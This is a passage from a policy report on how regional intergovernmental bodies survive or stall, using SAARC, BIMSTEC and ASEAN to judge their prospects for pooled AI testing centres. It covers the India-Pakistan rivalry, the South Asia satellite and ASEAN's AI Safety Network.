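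Regional organisations had about five times the risk of dissolution that global ones had, but most of the gap, and its statistical significance, disappears when successions and mergers no longer count as dissolutions. Regional bodies mostly seem to be reorganised more often, which is less worrying for a regional testing centre than a higher risk of closure. Organisations with more members also lasted longer, although Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cautions that successful organisations attract members. A large membership can make agreement harder and still help an organisation survive, because survival requires very little agreement.

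### When members leave

Members could also withdraw from a shared centre. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tracked withdrawals from 1909 to 2014 and found that, on average, a withdrawal did not measurably raise the risk that an organisation would die. Several members leaving in the same year made no clear difference either. Only 7 per cent of deaths followed a withdrawal, and in about 40 per cent of withdrawals the state later returned.

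The departure of a founding member, by contrast, raised an organisation's risk of dying about fivefold. But a quarrel can cause both the departure and the death. The Common Afro-Malagasy Economic Organization, a group of former French colonies, lost several founders during disagreements over its purpose and its relations with France, and it died in 1985. The founders' exits may have been a symptom of those disagreements rather than the cause of its death.

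Losing an economically powerful member was associated with survival, which surprised the two political scientists. Of 51 organisations that lost such a member, only five died. The statistical estimate is extreme, probably because no organisation in the data died in the year after such an exit. The result does not show that losing a rich member is good for an organisation. When the United States left the United Nations Industrial Development Organization in the mid-1990s, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff, restructured and survived. A testing centre that lost its main funder might also survive, but run fewer tests in fewer languages.

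Unasur, the Union of South American Nations, shows how little these averages can predict about a single organisation. Six of its twelve members, including Brazil, suspended their participation in 2018 after a long deadlock over the choice of a secretary-general. Brazil formally left the next year. It was both a founder and the largest economy, so the averages gave conflicting predictions: a founder's exit is associated with a greater risk to the organisation, but the largest economy's exit is associated with survival. Brazil rejoined under the old treaty in 2023.

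In between, Unasur had stopped working in practice, but it would not yet have counted as dead under the ten-year rule. Gray's trade measure suits it poorly because much of its work concerned defence, health and political crises.

### Dormant bodies that come back

Cases like this one support a more generous view of stagnation. In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray (2026) replaces her three categories with four states: life, stagnation, change and decline. She now compares an organisation's meetings and output with its own past levels. She argues that stagnation can be "politically useful dormancy" because a quiet organisation keeps its legal authority, records and contacts at low cost, and governments can revive it when politics changes.

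Her best example is the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which the United States set up in 1948 to help run the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for rebuilding Europe. When the money ran out in the 1950s, the members kept meeting but achieved less, and their talks on a free-trade area failed. In 1961 they turned the organisation into the OECD, which took on new work in economic data, country reviews and development aid.

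The members of that organisation were recovering industrial economies, and they found a new purpose for it within a few years. Most dormant bodies do worse. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organisations with no sign of activity for more than ten years mostly stayed inactive. Dormancy also looks less useful for a body that tests AI, because test results go out of date quickly.

The new method can also miss stagnation, because comparing an organisation with its own past shows no decline if it has always produced little. Gray says that flat output at a low level is stagnation, but someone still has to decide what counts as low, a decision that rested on the trade benchmark in 2018.

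Gray's brief distinguishes organisations whose members don't want action from those that lack capable staff. More money won't help if governments disagree, and new rules won't help if nobody wants the result. Her Caribbean comparison suggests that members' willingness and staff capacity can both matter among neighbours with similar problems. CARICOM's members often send delegates who can't commit their governments, and its secretariat can't enforce decisions, though some of its specialised agencies do better. The Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States, which Gray rates the strongest in the region, has fewer and more similar members and gave its officials real legal powers. Some of its members also share a telecoms regulator. The comparison can't separate the effect of the legal powers from that of the members' similarity.

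### The odds for a new technical body

Of the 561 organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, 47, or about 8 per cent, ceased to exist within ten years of their founding. The last of the 561 was founded in 2005 and she followed them to 2015, so the data cover the first ten years of every organisation. As a rough estimate, a new intergovernmental organisation therefore has a better than 90 per cent chance of still existing after ten years, and a technical one might do slightly better.

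That figure is too optimistic for a centre that ASEAN or the African Union set up under its own authority. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out organisations created by other organisations, and she notes earlier research that found such organisations ceased to exist significantly more often between 1981 and 1992. Her data also exclude agencies that governments announced but never opened, like the African Central Bank. Estimating the chance that a summit promise becomes a working AI testing centre would require data on those failures, which none of these studies include.

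Survival also doesn't show that an organisation is working well. If Gray's shares applied to testing as well as trade, which nobody has checked, an average organisation would spend more than a third of its life achieving less than it should. None of these studies measures whether governments use a technical body's results at home, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out budgets and voting rules because they are hard to compare across two centuries. Planners therefore can't use these statistics to judge whether majority voting or guaranteed funding would keep a testing centre productive.

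Gray suggests that governments should weigh how attractive a city is before they put a secretariat there. A pooled AI evaluation body would compete for engineers more with technology companies than with other regional organisations, and much of the work can be done remotely, so salaries may matter more than the city. But a country that insists on having the headquarters in its capital as a condition of joining could burden the organisation for decades, as happened with CARICOM.

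## SAARC: how rivalry between India and Pakistan stopped cooperation in South Asia

SAARC has not held a summit in twelve years, though no member has left. India refuses to attend a summit in Pakistan, and the charter gives the other six members no way to continue if either country stays out.

### How one member can stop everything

The SAARC charter's unanimity rule is so obstructive because projects must pass through several levels. Technical committees prepare them. The Standing Committee, made up of the foreign ministries' top civil servants, approves them and decides how to fund them. The foreign ministers decide whether SAARC should enter a new field. One member can block a project at any level, so even friendly members would often fail to agree.

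The founders presumably banned discussion of contentious issues to stop Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim, from taking over every meeting. But the two rules work badly together, because a government can block a meeting over a dispute that the members may not discuss when they do meet.

Article VII of the charter allows projects that involve more than two members but not all of them. However, the Standing Committee has to set up these projects, and its decisions must also be unanimous. A member can therefore stop its neighbours from running a project under SAARC's name even if it wouldn't have to take part.

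Summits are especially easy to block. According to NDTV's *The SAARC Freeze*, members host in alphabetical order, so Pakistan's turn comes regardless of its relations with India. The other members could skip Pakistan's turn only if Pakistan agreed.

Some of the earlier interruptions had little to do with Kashmir. The Annapurna Express' *SAARC's not-so-obvious issues* reports that there was no summit from 1999 to 2002 after a military coup in Pakistan, and that India withdrew from the 2005 summit in Dhaka because of differences with Bangladesh and a royal coup in Nepal. SAARC leaders held only eighteen summits from 1985 to 2014.

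### Twelve years without a summit

At SAARC's last summit, held in Kathmandu in 2014, Pakistan declined to sign three agreements meant to ease road trade and electricity sharing, as The Express Tribune's *Pakistan refuses to sign three multilateral pacts at SAARC summit* (2014) reported on the first day. Pakistan accepted the electricity agreement before the leaders left, but not the one on motor vehicles. India's new prime minister, Narendra Modi, warned that integration would happen "through Saarc or outside it".

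Pakistan was due to host the next summit in Islamabad in November 2016. That September, militants attacked an Indian army base at Uri, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and withdrew from the summit, and Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives and Sri Lanka withdrew as well. (The Diplomat's *SAARC Is Dead. Long Live Subregional Cooperation* names Pulwama as the place, but the Pulwama bombing happened in 2019.)

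The foreign ministers had last met formally that March, but they continued to meet informally around the UN General Assembly until September 2020. After the Taliban took power in Afghanistan in 2021, the members could not agree on who should represent the country. Nepal, which chairs SAARC, tried and failed to bring the ministers together in 2023 and 2024, according to *Regional cooperation in reverse* (2025), a report in The Rising Nepal.

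In 2020, SAARC members pledged $21.6 million to a Covid emergency fund that Modi had proposed, but the secretariat later told The Diplomat that it neither coordinated nor oversaw the fund and knew of no progress on it.

Relations got much worse after April 2025, when gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a resort in Indian-administered Kashmir. India responded by barring Pakistanis from SAARC's visa exemption scheme, one of the organisation's few practical results. In May the two nuclear-armed states fought for four days.

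Smaller members have nevertheless renewed their calls for a summit. Bangladesh's new government, which took office in February 2026, wants SAARC restarted. In July President Mohamed Muizzu of the Maldives offered to mediate. In Islamabad on 21 October he called for a summit as soon as possible, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Members push to revive SAARC, but India holds firm* (2026). Pakistan's ambassador to Nepal told Nepal News that his country will host the summit once all members agree to come.

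India has not changed its position. Responding to Muizzu, its foreign ministry said that people across South Asia know which country has obstructed SAARC (Raj, 2026, *India blames Pakistan for SAARC stagnation amid Maldives push*). That month, *The SAARC question* (2026), an editorial in Pakistan's Express Tribune, blamed the dormancy "almost entirely" on India's foreign policy. It seems fair to conclude, as NDTV does, that attacks linked to Pakistan triggered the freeze and that the freeze has suited India, which can now cooperate on its own terms with the neighbours it likes.

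Each proposed replacement would leave out one of the two rivals. India promotes BIMSTEC, a Bay of Bengal grouping without Pakistan. Pakistan's deputy prime minister, Ishaq Dar, has suggested opening a three-way initiative with Bangladesh and China to other countries in the region, according to The Annapurna Express' *A decade of SAARC's inertia*.

### The South Asia satellite

A communications satellite is the clearest test of whether technical cooperation could go ahead despite the rivalry. SAARC's members first discussed one in 1998, but Brookings India's *Cooperation in Outer Space* records that nothing came of it. On 30 June 2014 Modi asked the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) to build one for India's neighbours, as his government later told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. He repeated the offer at the Kathmandu summit.

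The satellite would carry twelve transponders, which pick up signals from the ground and relay them elsewhere, and each country would get at least one. India would pay for the satellite and its launch, and its neighbours would pay only for their own ground stations.

All the members attended a conference in New Delhi on 22 June 2015. India still needed their consent to the satellite's frequencies and orbital position, which states register with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. The Space Review's *Improving South Asian space cooperation* describes several members' concerns. Sri Lanka agreed only after India changed the text so that Sri Lanka could still launch its own satellite. Bangladesh was already planning one, and Afghanistan, which had recently leased a satellite, asked about getting more transponders.

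In June 2015, Pakistan offered money and technical help for the satellite project, then asked for SAARC to take charge of it. India refused both. That August, India also refused the secretariat's request to refer the satellite to SAARC's technical committee on science and technology, according to *India's Regional Diplomacy Reaches Outer Space* (Set, 2017). India said the satellite was a gift, not a joint project. Pakistan also feared that India could eavesdrop on its strategic communications, according to The Space Review.

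Pakistan withdrew from the SAARC satellite project in March 2016. An Indian spokesman said that the satellite therefore "cannot be called a SAARC satellite" (News Nation, *Pakistan opts out of PM Modi's ambitious SAARC satellite project*), and it became the South Asia Satellite. When India launched it, a spokesman for Pakistan's Foreign Office said Pakistan had been ready to share its expertise, but that India had chosen a "solo flight", wanting to build, launch and operate the satellite alone while registering it with the ITU as a SAARC satellite (Dawn, 2017).

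Indian commentators give a different account. Raja Mohan (2016), in *Raja Mandala*, calls Pakistan's refusal a veto and praises India for creating a "two-speed SAARC" where willing members move first. The dates support part of each account. Pakistan offered help and India turned it down. But a SAARC committee would have worked by unanimity, so accepting Pakistan's request would have given Pakistan a veto over a satellite that India was paying for. It is hard to tell whether Pakistan wanted a share in the project or a way to delay it.

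Pakistan withdrew six months before the attack at Uri, so the withdrawal was not revenge for the summit boycott that followed the attack, though The Diplomat's *The Trouble With South Asian Regionalism* presents it that way.

India launched the satellite on 5 May 2017, less than three years after Modi's request. The satellite cost about 2.35 billion rupees ($36 million), and the whole project cost nearly twice that. The Express Tribune's *India calls satellite 'gift to South Asia', Pakistan says no thanks* (2017), a Reuters report, listed six neighbours as having agreed to use it, but Set notes that Afghanistan had still not formally joined.

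Far fewer countries have used it. Bhutan, an early user, had connected three remote blocks by satellite and nearly finished its ground station by late 2018, an official told SpaceTech Asia. ISRO's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) describes networks in only three neighbouring countries, Bhutan, Bangladesh and the Maldives, which use them for television, internet access, disaster management and critical telephone links.

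Nepal's plans for the satellite were slow to progress. In a 2017 presentation to the ITU, Nepali officials set out plans for 200 terminals, including 100 for remote teaching and 50 for telemedicine. But Nepal had to build its own hub stations, and it had not answered India's offer to train its engineers when The Himalayan Times reported on the plan. The two governments did not sign an agreement to set up the network until 23 November 2026, according to Prokerala's *India, Nepal sign MoU for SATCOM Network using South Asia satellite* (2026). By then, more than nine years of the satellite's planned life of just over twelve years had passed.

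Unlike most SAARC projects, the satellite exists and some members use it. The project could go ahead without the member that objected because one state could afford all of it and didn't need anyone else's engineers. But the other members had little say in it. A country that gave its neighbours a finished set of AI tests would have the same advantages and the same problem, since it alone would have chosen which risks to test for. The neighbours would also need staff who could run the tests, just as Nepal needed ground stations.

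### The technical bodies that survived

The freeze did not close SAARC's technical bodies. The *India-SAARC brief* (2026) from India's Ministry of External Affairs lists eight that still function and says that their governing boards still meet. The Programming Committee, a group of mid-level officials, met in Kathmandu in February 2026. Diplomat Nepal argues from such evidence that SAARC works technically even if it doesn't politically, and points out that the members keep appointing secretaries-general when they could leave the post empty.

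Meetings and appointments are weak evidence of cooperation, though. By the end of 2025 the secretariat was mostly attending forums and holding events such as webinars on energy, according to the Rising Nepal report. The secretariat had not published its online newsletter since 2020.

The South Asian University in New Delhi is arguably SAARC's most concrete achievement. The members agreed to create it in 2007, and it has taught students since 2010, up to doctoral level. India paid the full capital cost and covers 59 per cent of the running costs, so the university depends on the Indian government. As the host, India has a reason to keep paying.

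The South Asian Regional Standards Organization in Dhaka is more relevant to AI testing, because its job is to get eight countries to accept the same product requirements. India counts it among the functioning bodies, but The Annapurna Express' *SAARC*, an article on the free trade area, found no progress on harmonising products or on quality control. A regional standard has little value if customs officers still apply national ones.

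The disaster centre has done worst. Its useful 2011 report found that South Asia had only 20 to 30 per cent of the weather-observation network that the World Meteorological Organization suggests for the tropics. The centre is missing from India's 2026 list of functioning institutions. The Annapurna Express reported that SAARC remained inactive throughout the floods that devastated Sri Lanka in 2025.

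### BIMSTEC

BIMSTEC, the Bay of Bengal Initiative for Multi-Sectoral Technical and Economic Cooperation, offers a rough comparison because it includes five of SAARC's members (Bangladesh, Bhutan, India, Nepal and Sri Lanka), along with Myanmar and Thailand, but not Pakistan. If Pakistan's presence were SAARC's only problem, BIMSTEC should do much better.

BIMSTEC does meet, but its leaders held only six summits between its founding in 1997 and April 2025, a third as many as SAARC held in its first thirty years. Its members signed a framework for a free trade area in 2004 but still had not created one when they met in 2025. On technology, India hosts a BIMSTEC weather and climate centre, and in 2022 the members agreed to set up a technology transfer facility in Colombo. These are small results for a body set up partly for technical cooperation, and it has built nothing comparable to the satellite.

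BIMSTEC, which does not include Pakistan, also requires consensus under its charter, in force since 2024. India has disputes with other BIMSTEC members, including Bangladesh, which wants India to return Sheikh Hasina, the former prime minister who fled there in 2024.

Smaller groups have similar trouble. After Pakistan refused the motor vehicle agreement, India signed a version with Bangladesh, Bhutan and Nepal in 2015. Bhutan later opted out, saying it could not regulate the flow of people and goods.

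### Does the rivalry explain everything?

The rivalry explains the missing summits well, but it explains less of SAARC's poor results while the leaders were still meeting. Trade within South Asia is only about 5 per cent of the region's total trade, against about 25 per cent for ASEAN, even though a free trade agreement has been in force since 2006. The Annapurna Express' article on that agreement attributes the low trade to long lists of exempt goods, extra border charges and bad roads. Nepal, Bangladesh, Bhutan and Sri Lanka each exempt 900 to 1,000 products, largely to protect customs revenue, a motive unrelated to Kashmir. Low trade also means that few companies press for common rules, and in Mattli's theory, integration starts with that pressure.

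India's size is a separate problem. It has roughly three-quarters of the region's people, economy and land, so smaller neighbours often suspect that its projects are tools of dominance, while India has worried that they might use SAARC to gang up on it. Joyeeta Bhattacharjee, an Indian researcher quoted in The Annapurna Express, adds that governments find it easier to deal with one country at a time than with seven.

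SAARC's central institutions are also weak. Shambhu Ram Simkhada, a former Nepali diplomat, says that its secretary-general ranks below an ambassador. Members contribute little money, and India, Pakistan and Bangladesh have opposed accepting funds from outside powers.

The rivalry between India and Pakistan is probably enough to keep SAARC frozen, but ending it would probably bring back the summits without fixing the trade barriers or the secretariat. Distrust between the two countries from the start may partly explain why governments never strengthened SAARC, since both were reluctant to join and Nepal and Bangladesh had to persuade them. But hostility alone need not prevent technical work. Israel and Iran, for example, share SESAME, a laboratory in Jordan.

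### Scoring the five conditions

| Condition | SAARC | South Asia satellite | BIMSTEC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No paralysing rivalry | No | Yes, once Pakistan had left | Mostly, though India and Bangladesh are at odds |
| One member cannot block | No | Yes, India decided alone | No |
| One state leads and pays | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Secure money and staff | No | Yes in orbit, no on the ground | Weak |
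| Output each member can use at home | Rarely | Three neighbours so far | Little |

India's leadership of SAARC is the hardest entry to judge. India pays for the university and still funds other SAARC institutions, so it still has some interest in the organization. But it spends most readily on things it hosts or controls, and it won't use its influence to restart the summits. The Diplomat's *Beyond Terrorism* (2025) reports that some analysts see its hard line on Pakistan as partly a way to strengthen its position in the region.

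A SAARC office for AI testing would need the approval of the Standing Committee, which has not met since March 2016. But governments can publish test questions without anyone's approval. People speak Bengali in both India and Bangladesh, Tamil in India and Sri Lanka, and Urdu in India and Pakistan, so a government could use a test that a neighbour wrote for its own ministries, even if one refuses to meet the other.

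## ASEAN: digital agreements and the AI Safety Network

Like SAARC, ASEAN has a weak secretariat and lets any member block a decision. But its leaders meet twice a year, and on 14 November 2026 ministers from all eleven members signed a binding digital agreement in Manila. Thailand and Cambodia signed even though their armies had fought along their border in 2025.

ASEAN's difficulties usually start after its members sign an agreement. Its leaders created a regional AI Safety Network in October 2025. More than a year later, there is no public evidence that the network has tested anything.

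### How ASEAN decides

ASEAN's members seldom vote. Officials consult each other in private, revise the text until nobody objects, and then adopt it. Diplomats often describe this process with the Malay words *musyawarah* (consultation) and *mufakat* (consensus). A government can let a plan pass without supporting it and then ignore it, and it has little reason to block a plan that places no burden on it.

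Members also promise in the charter not to interfere in each other's internal affairs. In practice this means no inspections, no fines and little public criticism. Governments therefore weaken a text before they adopt it, and nobody checks afterwards whether they carry it out. In *From Soft Law to Hard Rules*, published in Modern Diplomacy, political science graduate Kyle Dane Ballogan points out that most ASEAN documents cannot impose obligations or penalties unless the members agree to a treaty.

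An AI proposal typically starts in the Working Group on AI Governance, goes to senior digital officials and then to the digital ministers, and may reach the leaders. A member can object at any stage, as in SAARC, but objections usually soften the text rather than block it. One recent project gathered advice on AI from companies. ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2026), which the digital ministers adopted in Hanoi in January, describes the project's recommendations as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks" and says each member could choose the parts that suited it.

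The ASEAN chair rotates every year, and each chair wants an achievement to show for its term. *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*, a press release from MyDIGITAL, an agency of Malaysia's digital ministry, calls the network "a key legacy" of Malaysia's year as chair in 2025. The Philippines took over in 2026 and made AI for small businesses its priority. There is no sign that either the Philippines or Singapore, the chair for 2027, opposes the network. But a project can lose its strongest supporter after a year, before it has hired any staff.

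ASEAN applies its rules more flexibly than SAARC does. Myanmar was due to chair ASEAN in 2026, but in 2023 the other leaders gave that year to the Philippines. They had kept Myanmar's military rulers out of their summits since 2021, the year of the coup. SAARC's members, by contrast, have never managed to skip Pakistan's turn. ASEAN's members still fail to reach consensus on harder questions. In 2012 their foreign ministers ended their annual meeting without a joint statement for the first time in 45 years because they could not agree on what to write about the South China Sea.

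Non-interference would also limit what a shared AI test could cover. Insulting the king is a serious crime in Thailand, but the same words would be lawful in the Philippines. A regional test that treated a chatbot's insults to the king as harmful would apply Thai law to every member, while Thailand might not want a test that ignored them. Fraud would be much easier to agree on. The digital ministers called in January for urgent action against scams and already have a working group on them, and no government is likely to defend a chatbot that writes fake bank messages in Vietnamese.

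### Three earlier promises

ASEAN's Digital Masterplan 2025 ran from 2021 to 2025 and had eight intended outcomes. At the Hanoi meeting, the ministers recognised its "successful completion" and praised members' work on its 82 approved projects. But a project can be a study, a workshop or a set of guidelines, so the number of projects is weak evidence that the outcomes improved. In their joint statement, the ministers mentioned a separate completion report but gave no figures for the outcomes. They also launched a new masterplan, which runs to 2030, and approved 17 projects for its first year.

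Much of what the digital ministers produce is non-binding advice. In Hanoi they welcomed guidelines on repairing undersea cables, fighting phone scams and regulating online platforms. Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026) also lists a guide on data centres that Malaysia initiated.

ASEAN's best example of a working service is a platform that national cybersecurity teams use to exchange information about threats. The ministers reported that every member and the ASEAN secretariat had been using it since May 2025. It probably works because the national teams already existed and each wants the others' warnings. Most ASEAN members have no comparable team for testing AI.

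The Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) is a stronger commitment. Ranosa-Joshi (2026), in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*, describes it as ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. It sets common rules on digital trade, cross-border data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. Negotiations ran from September 2023 to May 2026.

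DEFA was not yet in force in early December 2026. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that Singapore's trade ministry expects it to take effect 180 days after the signing, which would be 13 May 2027. But as of 15 November, the members had not published the text or the ratification procedure, according to *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether one slow parliament might delay it. The precedent is discouraging. DEFA replaces an agreement on electronic commerce that ASEAN's members signed in January 2019 and that did not take effect until December 2021.

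Members that are ready can start a joint project under DEFA, and others can join later. For example, a few governments could agree to let data in one industry move freely between them. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, told reporters that ASEAN could therefore progress "not at the slowest member" but at its own pace. This flexibility may well be what made a binding agreement acceptable to all eleven members. But DEFA may therefore commit them to less than its name suggests, and outsiders can't judge how much less until the text is published.

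Policymakers hope DEFA will help raise the region's digital economy to as much as $2 trillion by 2030, but that figure is a poor guide to what the agreement will achieve. Cepeda cites a report by Google, the Singaporean investor Temasek and the consultancy Bain, which puts the digital economy at $368 billion in 2026 and has it passing $1 trillion only by 2035. Reaching $2 trillion by 2030 would require growth of about 53 per cent a year from that 2026 level, though the two forecasts may define the digital economy differently.

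ASEAN had more trouble choosing a site for a regional health centre. In November 2020, its leaders announced a centre for public health emergencies and emerging diseases, and Japan offered about $50 million for it. Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam all wanted to host it. Because the members could not outvote any of the three, they took until May 2022 to agree to divide the centre among all three countries. Thailand opened an office for the centre's secretariat that August, but the members still had to conclude the agreement that would formally establish the centre.

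The delay arose mainly because the three governments disagreed about who would get the jobs and the prestige. Money was a minor factor because an outsider had offered it, and nobody disputed the centre's purpose in the middle of a pandemic. The compromise gave each government a share but left the centre with three sites to staff and coordinate. Malaysia avoided this argument over the AI Safety Network by proposing the network and offering to host it while chairing ASEAN.

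### How the AI Safety Network began

Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced the proposal at the digital ministers' meeting in Bangkok in January 2025. The think tank ISIS Malaysia described its aims as safety research, responsible use of AI and common standards, and argued that one network would be more practical than separate national institutes in a region with such unequal resources. It also warned the Malaysian government that its National AI Office was new and needed to build up its own rules and expertise before it could credibly lead neighbouring countries.

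The ministers endorsed the project in Bangkok. Weekly Echo's *Malaysia champions ASEAN AI Safety Network for safer, innovative regional AI ecosystem* reports that the Malaysia Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution then led a feasibility study and consulted the other members. In *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* (2025), delivered that August, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, said he looked forward to the network's formal establishment by early 2026.

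ASEAN's leaders adopted the declaration that created the network in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. It commits them to very little. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, a summary from a civil-society project, describes the network as voluntary, non-binding and respectful of national sovereignty. The functions it lists include sharing knowledge, coordinating research and supporting the development of safeguards, but not testing AI models. The leaders left the operating framework and a sustainable funding model to the digital ministers, and they asked Malaysia to submit a formal proposal.

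Expectations were nevertheless specific. Gobind told reporters that month that an office in Kuala Lumpur would coordinate the network's programmes, and Razak (2025) reported in *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network* that it should begin work in early 2026. In December, the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) reported that a dedicated secretariat would run the network and a governing council of senior ASEAN officials would set its direction. Malaysia would present the details to the digital ministers in January.

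The outcome of that meeting is partly unclear. According to Bernama, Gobind announced on 17 January 2026 that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur and that the ministers had endorsed the declaration. The leaders had already adopted the declaration, but the network still lacked an approved plan and funding, and the ministers' joint statement contains neither. It records the members' commitment "to operationalise the Network" and planned work with the World Bank, but doesn't give the secretariat's location.

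At the same meeting, the ministers adopted ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), which puts the Working Group on AI Governance in the lead and describes the network as one of the "supporting mechanisms". Singapore led that working group in 2025, according to *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025). Malaysia's network therefore works under a group that Singapore has led, which could help the network if the two governments cooperate and stifle it if they don't.

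### What has happened since January 2026

By early December 2026 neither ASEAN nor the Malaysian government appeared to have published a budget, staff numbers, an adopted operating plan or any AI test results for the network, and there was no clear public record that the Kuala Lumpur office had opened. Officials may be working there quietly, perhaps on loan from the Malaysian ministry. But a ministry in Laos cannot use test results it hasn't heard of, and the network would have had strong reason to publicise any test it had finished.

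ASEAN's attention had meanwhile moved to other AI projects. The Philippines had 19 economic priorities for its year as chair, and at the May summit in Cebu the leaders looked forward to a declaration on AI for small businesses as a way to carry them out (ASEAN, chair's statement, 2026). At an AI conference in Shanghai in July, the secretary-general presented DEFA as a place where the members would cooperate on AI (ASEAN, *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance*, 2026).

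Other ASEAN plans for AI have had similar trouble. Ballogan writes that ASEAN adopted a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030 in March 2025. Chua and colleagues, writing that August, describe it as released but not yet endorsed or implemented. Chong (2026), in *ASEAN Resilience*, describes an "operationalisation gap" in which ASEAN can identify its weaknesses and design frameworks but struggles to make them work when it needs them. His main examples are energy supplies and the fighting between Thailand and Cambodia, not the network, but the description fits it.

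It is too early to call the network stalled, since its office was due to open less than a year ago and some agencies take much longer to start. The digital ministers next meet in Bandar Seri Begawan, Brunei, in January 2027. If they approve a budget and an operating plan, the network will have lost about a year. If they adopt another statement of commitment instead, it will start to resemble the health centre, but without Japanese funding.

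### Unequal starting points

The members would bring very different resources to a shared test. Singapore is the only one with an institute in the International Network, and it has led the network's joint tests. It has built AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems, and SEA-LION, an open language model trained on Southeast Asian languages. Users have downloaded SEA-LION more than 200,000 times, according to Baharudin (2026), *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*. Singapore also led the drafting of the 2024 ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, according to *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, a page from its media and technology regulator, IMDA.

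Vietnam has gone furthest in AI legislation. Its National Assembly passed a comprehensive AI law in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. The law sorts AI systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on the riskiest. Somebody has to check whether high-risk systems meet those duties, so Vietnam could have more use for a regional test than members with only voluntary guidelines.

Most of the others are at an earlier stage. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Malaysia has a national AI office, while Indonesia has a national strategy and plans for a regulation. Ballogan names Myanmar, Cambodia, Laos and Timor-Leste as the members least ready for AI. Chua and colleagues found that shortages of good data and skilled people are common across the region. An ASEAN presentation published by Development Asia (2026) lists talent shortages, unequal infrastructure and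 fragmented governance as the region's main AI challenges.

These differences matter most for tests in Khmer or Lao, because Singapore cannot easily supply people who know both the language and the local scams. The countries that most need help with such tests also have the fewest people to write them. Some outside support exists through the *ASEAN-Japan Digital Work Plan 2026* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which includes a plan to take up research proposals from Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, though for digital technology in general rather than AI safety.

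The network need not cost much. If it hired ten people and spent $2 million a year on salaries and access to models, the cost split equally among the eleven members would be about $182,000 each. Timor-Leste might object to paying as much as Singapore, but Malaysia or Singapore could easily cover the whole amount. The region can probably afford the testing, but the leaders adopted the declaration without deciding who would pay, which made it easy to adopt.

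Hiring may be harder. Gray's finding about where organisations put their offices suggests that the city matters, and Kuala Lumpur is a large city with a technology industry. But Singapore is an hour's flight away and pays engineers much more. Singapore's institute and companies there would want to hire engineers who had learned to test models at the network's office.

### Working with both the United States and China

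ASEAN's members want technology and money from both China and the United States. In Hanoi the digital ministers endorsed 2026 work plans with both countries, and welcomed others with partners including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. The American plan continues earlier work on AI, cybersecurity, cloud computing and online scams. The Chinese plan covers infrastructure, open-source technology and digital security. In May 2026 ASEAN's secretary-general spoke at the inauguration of a China-ASEAN AI Industry Innovation Center, according to ASEAN (2026). The centre is meant to promote industry rather than test models, but it opened while the AI Safety Network still had no published plan.

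Malaysia, the network's host, is trying to keep its distance from foreign companies while working with foreign governments. At the November 2026 summit in Manila, it called for closer cooperation with China on AI rules and safeguards (The Star, *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*, 2026). Its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, warned there that global technology corporations must not dictate how AI develops (The Star, *Stronger AI safeguards needed*, 2026).

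This balancing could make it harder to access models. People in Southeast Asia use both American and Chinese chatbots, and a regional tester would need to convince users and developers that it treats the two countries' models alike. An American company might hesitate to show an unreleased model to an office that works closely with Chinese agencies, and a Chinese company might hesitate if the office had American partners. Testing released models through their APIs would avoid most of this problem.

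Computing power is another weak point. The Star's *Post-Jensen Huang US chip curbs threaten South-East Asia's AI boom* (2026) warns that the region may face tighter American rules on the export and use of advanced chips. An ASEAN testing centre that bought its own processors would be much more exposed to those rules than a small team that paid API fees.

Southeast Asians disagree about how much technological independence they need. Phar Kim Beng, a Malaysian professor, argues in The Star's *Vital for Asean to invest in STEM education, AI development* (2026) that ASEAN can stay neutral between the two powers only if it remains technologically independent. Baharudin reports that Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, thinks it unrealistic for most countries to own every layer of AI, from the chips to the applications. She wants them to be able to govern AI and choose their own partners.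 Teo's position seems stronger for testing, because a tester has to control the questions and the scoring but can rent nearly everything else.

### Should the commitments be binding?

The case for voluntary methods starts from the differences among ASEAN's members. The Lowy Institute argues that such methods give countries with little in common the flexibility to take part, and time to catch up without premature regulation. Chua and colleagues similarly advise ASEAN to bring national approaches closer together rather than enforce uniform rules. Laos might be unable to meet a duty that Singapore could meet immediately, so a binding rule would have to be weak enough for Laos or exempt it. Chong observes that ASEAN tends to absorb incremental and voluntary ideas successfully. Much useful testing doesn't need to be mandatory. If a good test in Tagalog were free, a hospital in Manila could consult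 it before buying a chatbot, whatever agreements its government had signed.

The Lowy Institute also warns that without follow-through, the voluntary approach "could slip into insignificance" and members might drift towards European, American or Chinese rules instead of their own. It recommends a regional mechanism to review whether members carry out the principles, and a national AI office in every country. Such a review would be a real change for ASEAN, because governments would have to comment on each other's domestic policies.

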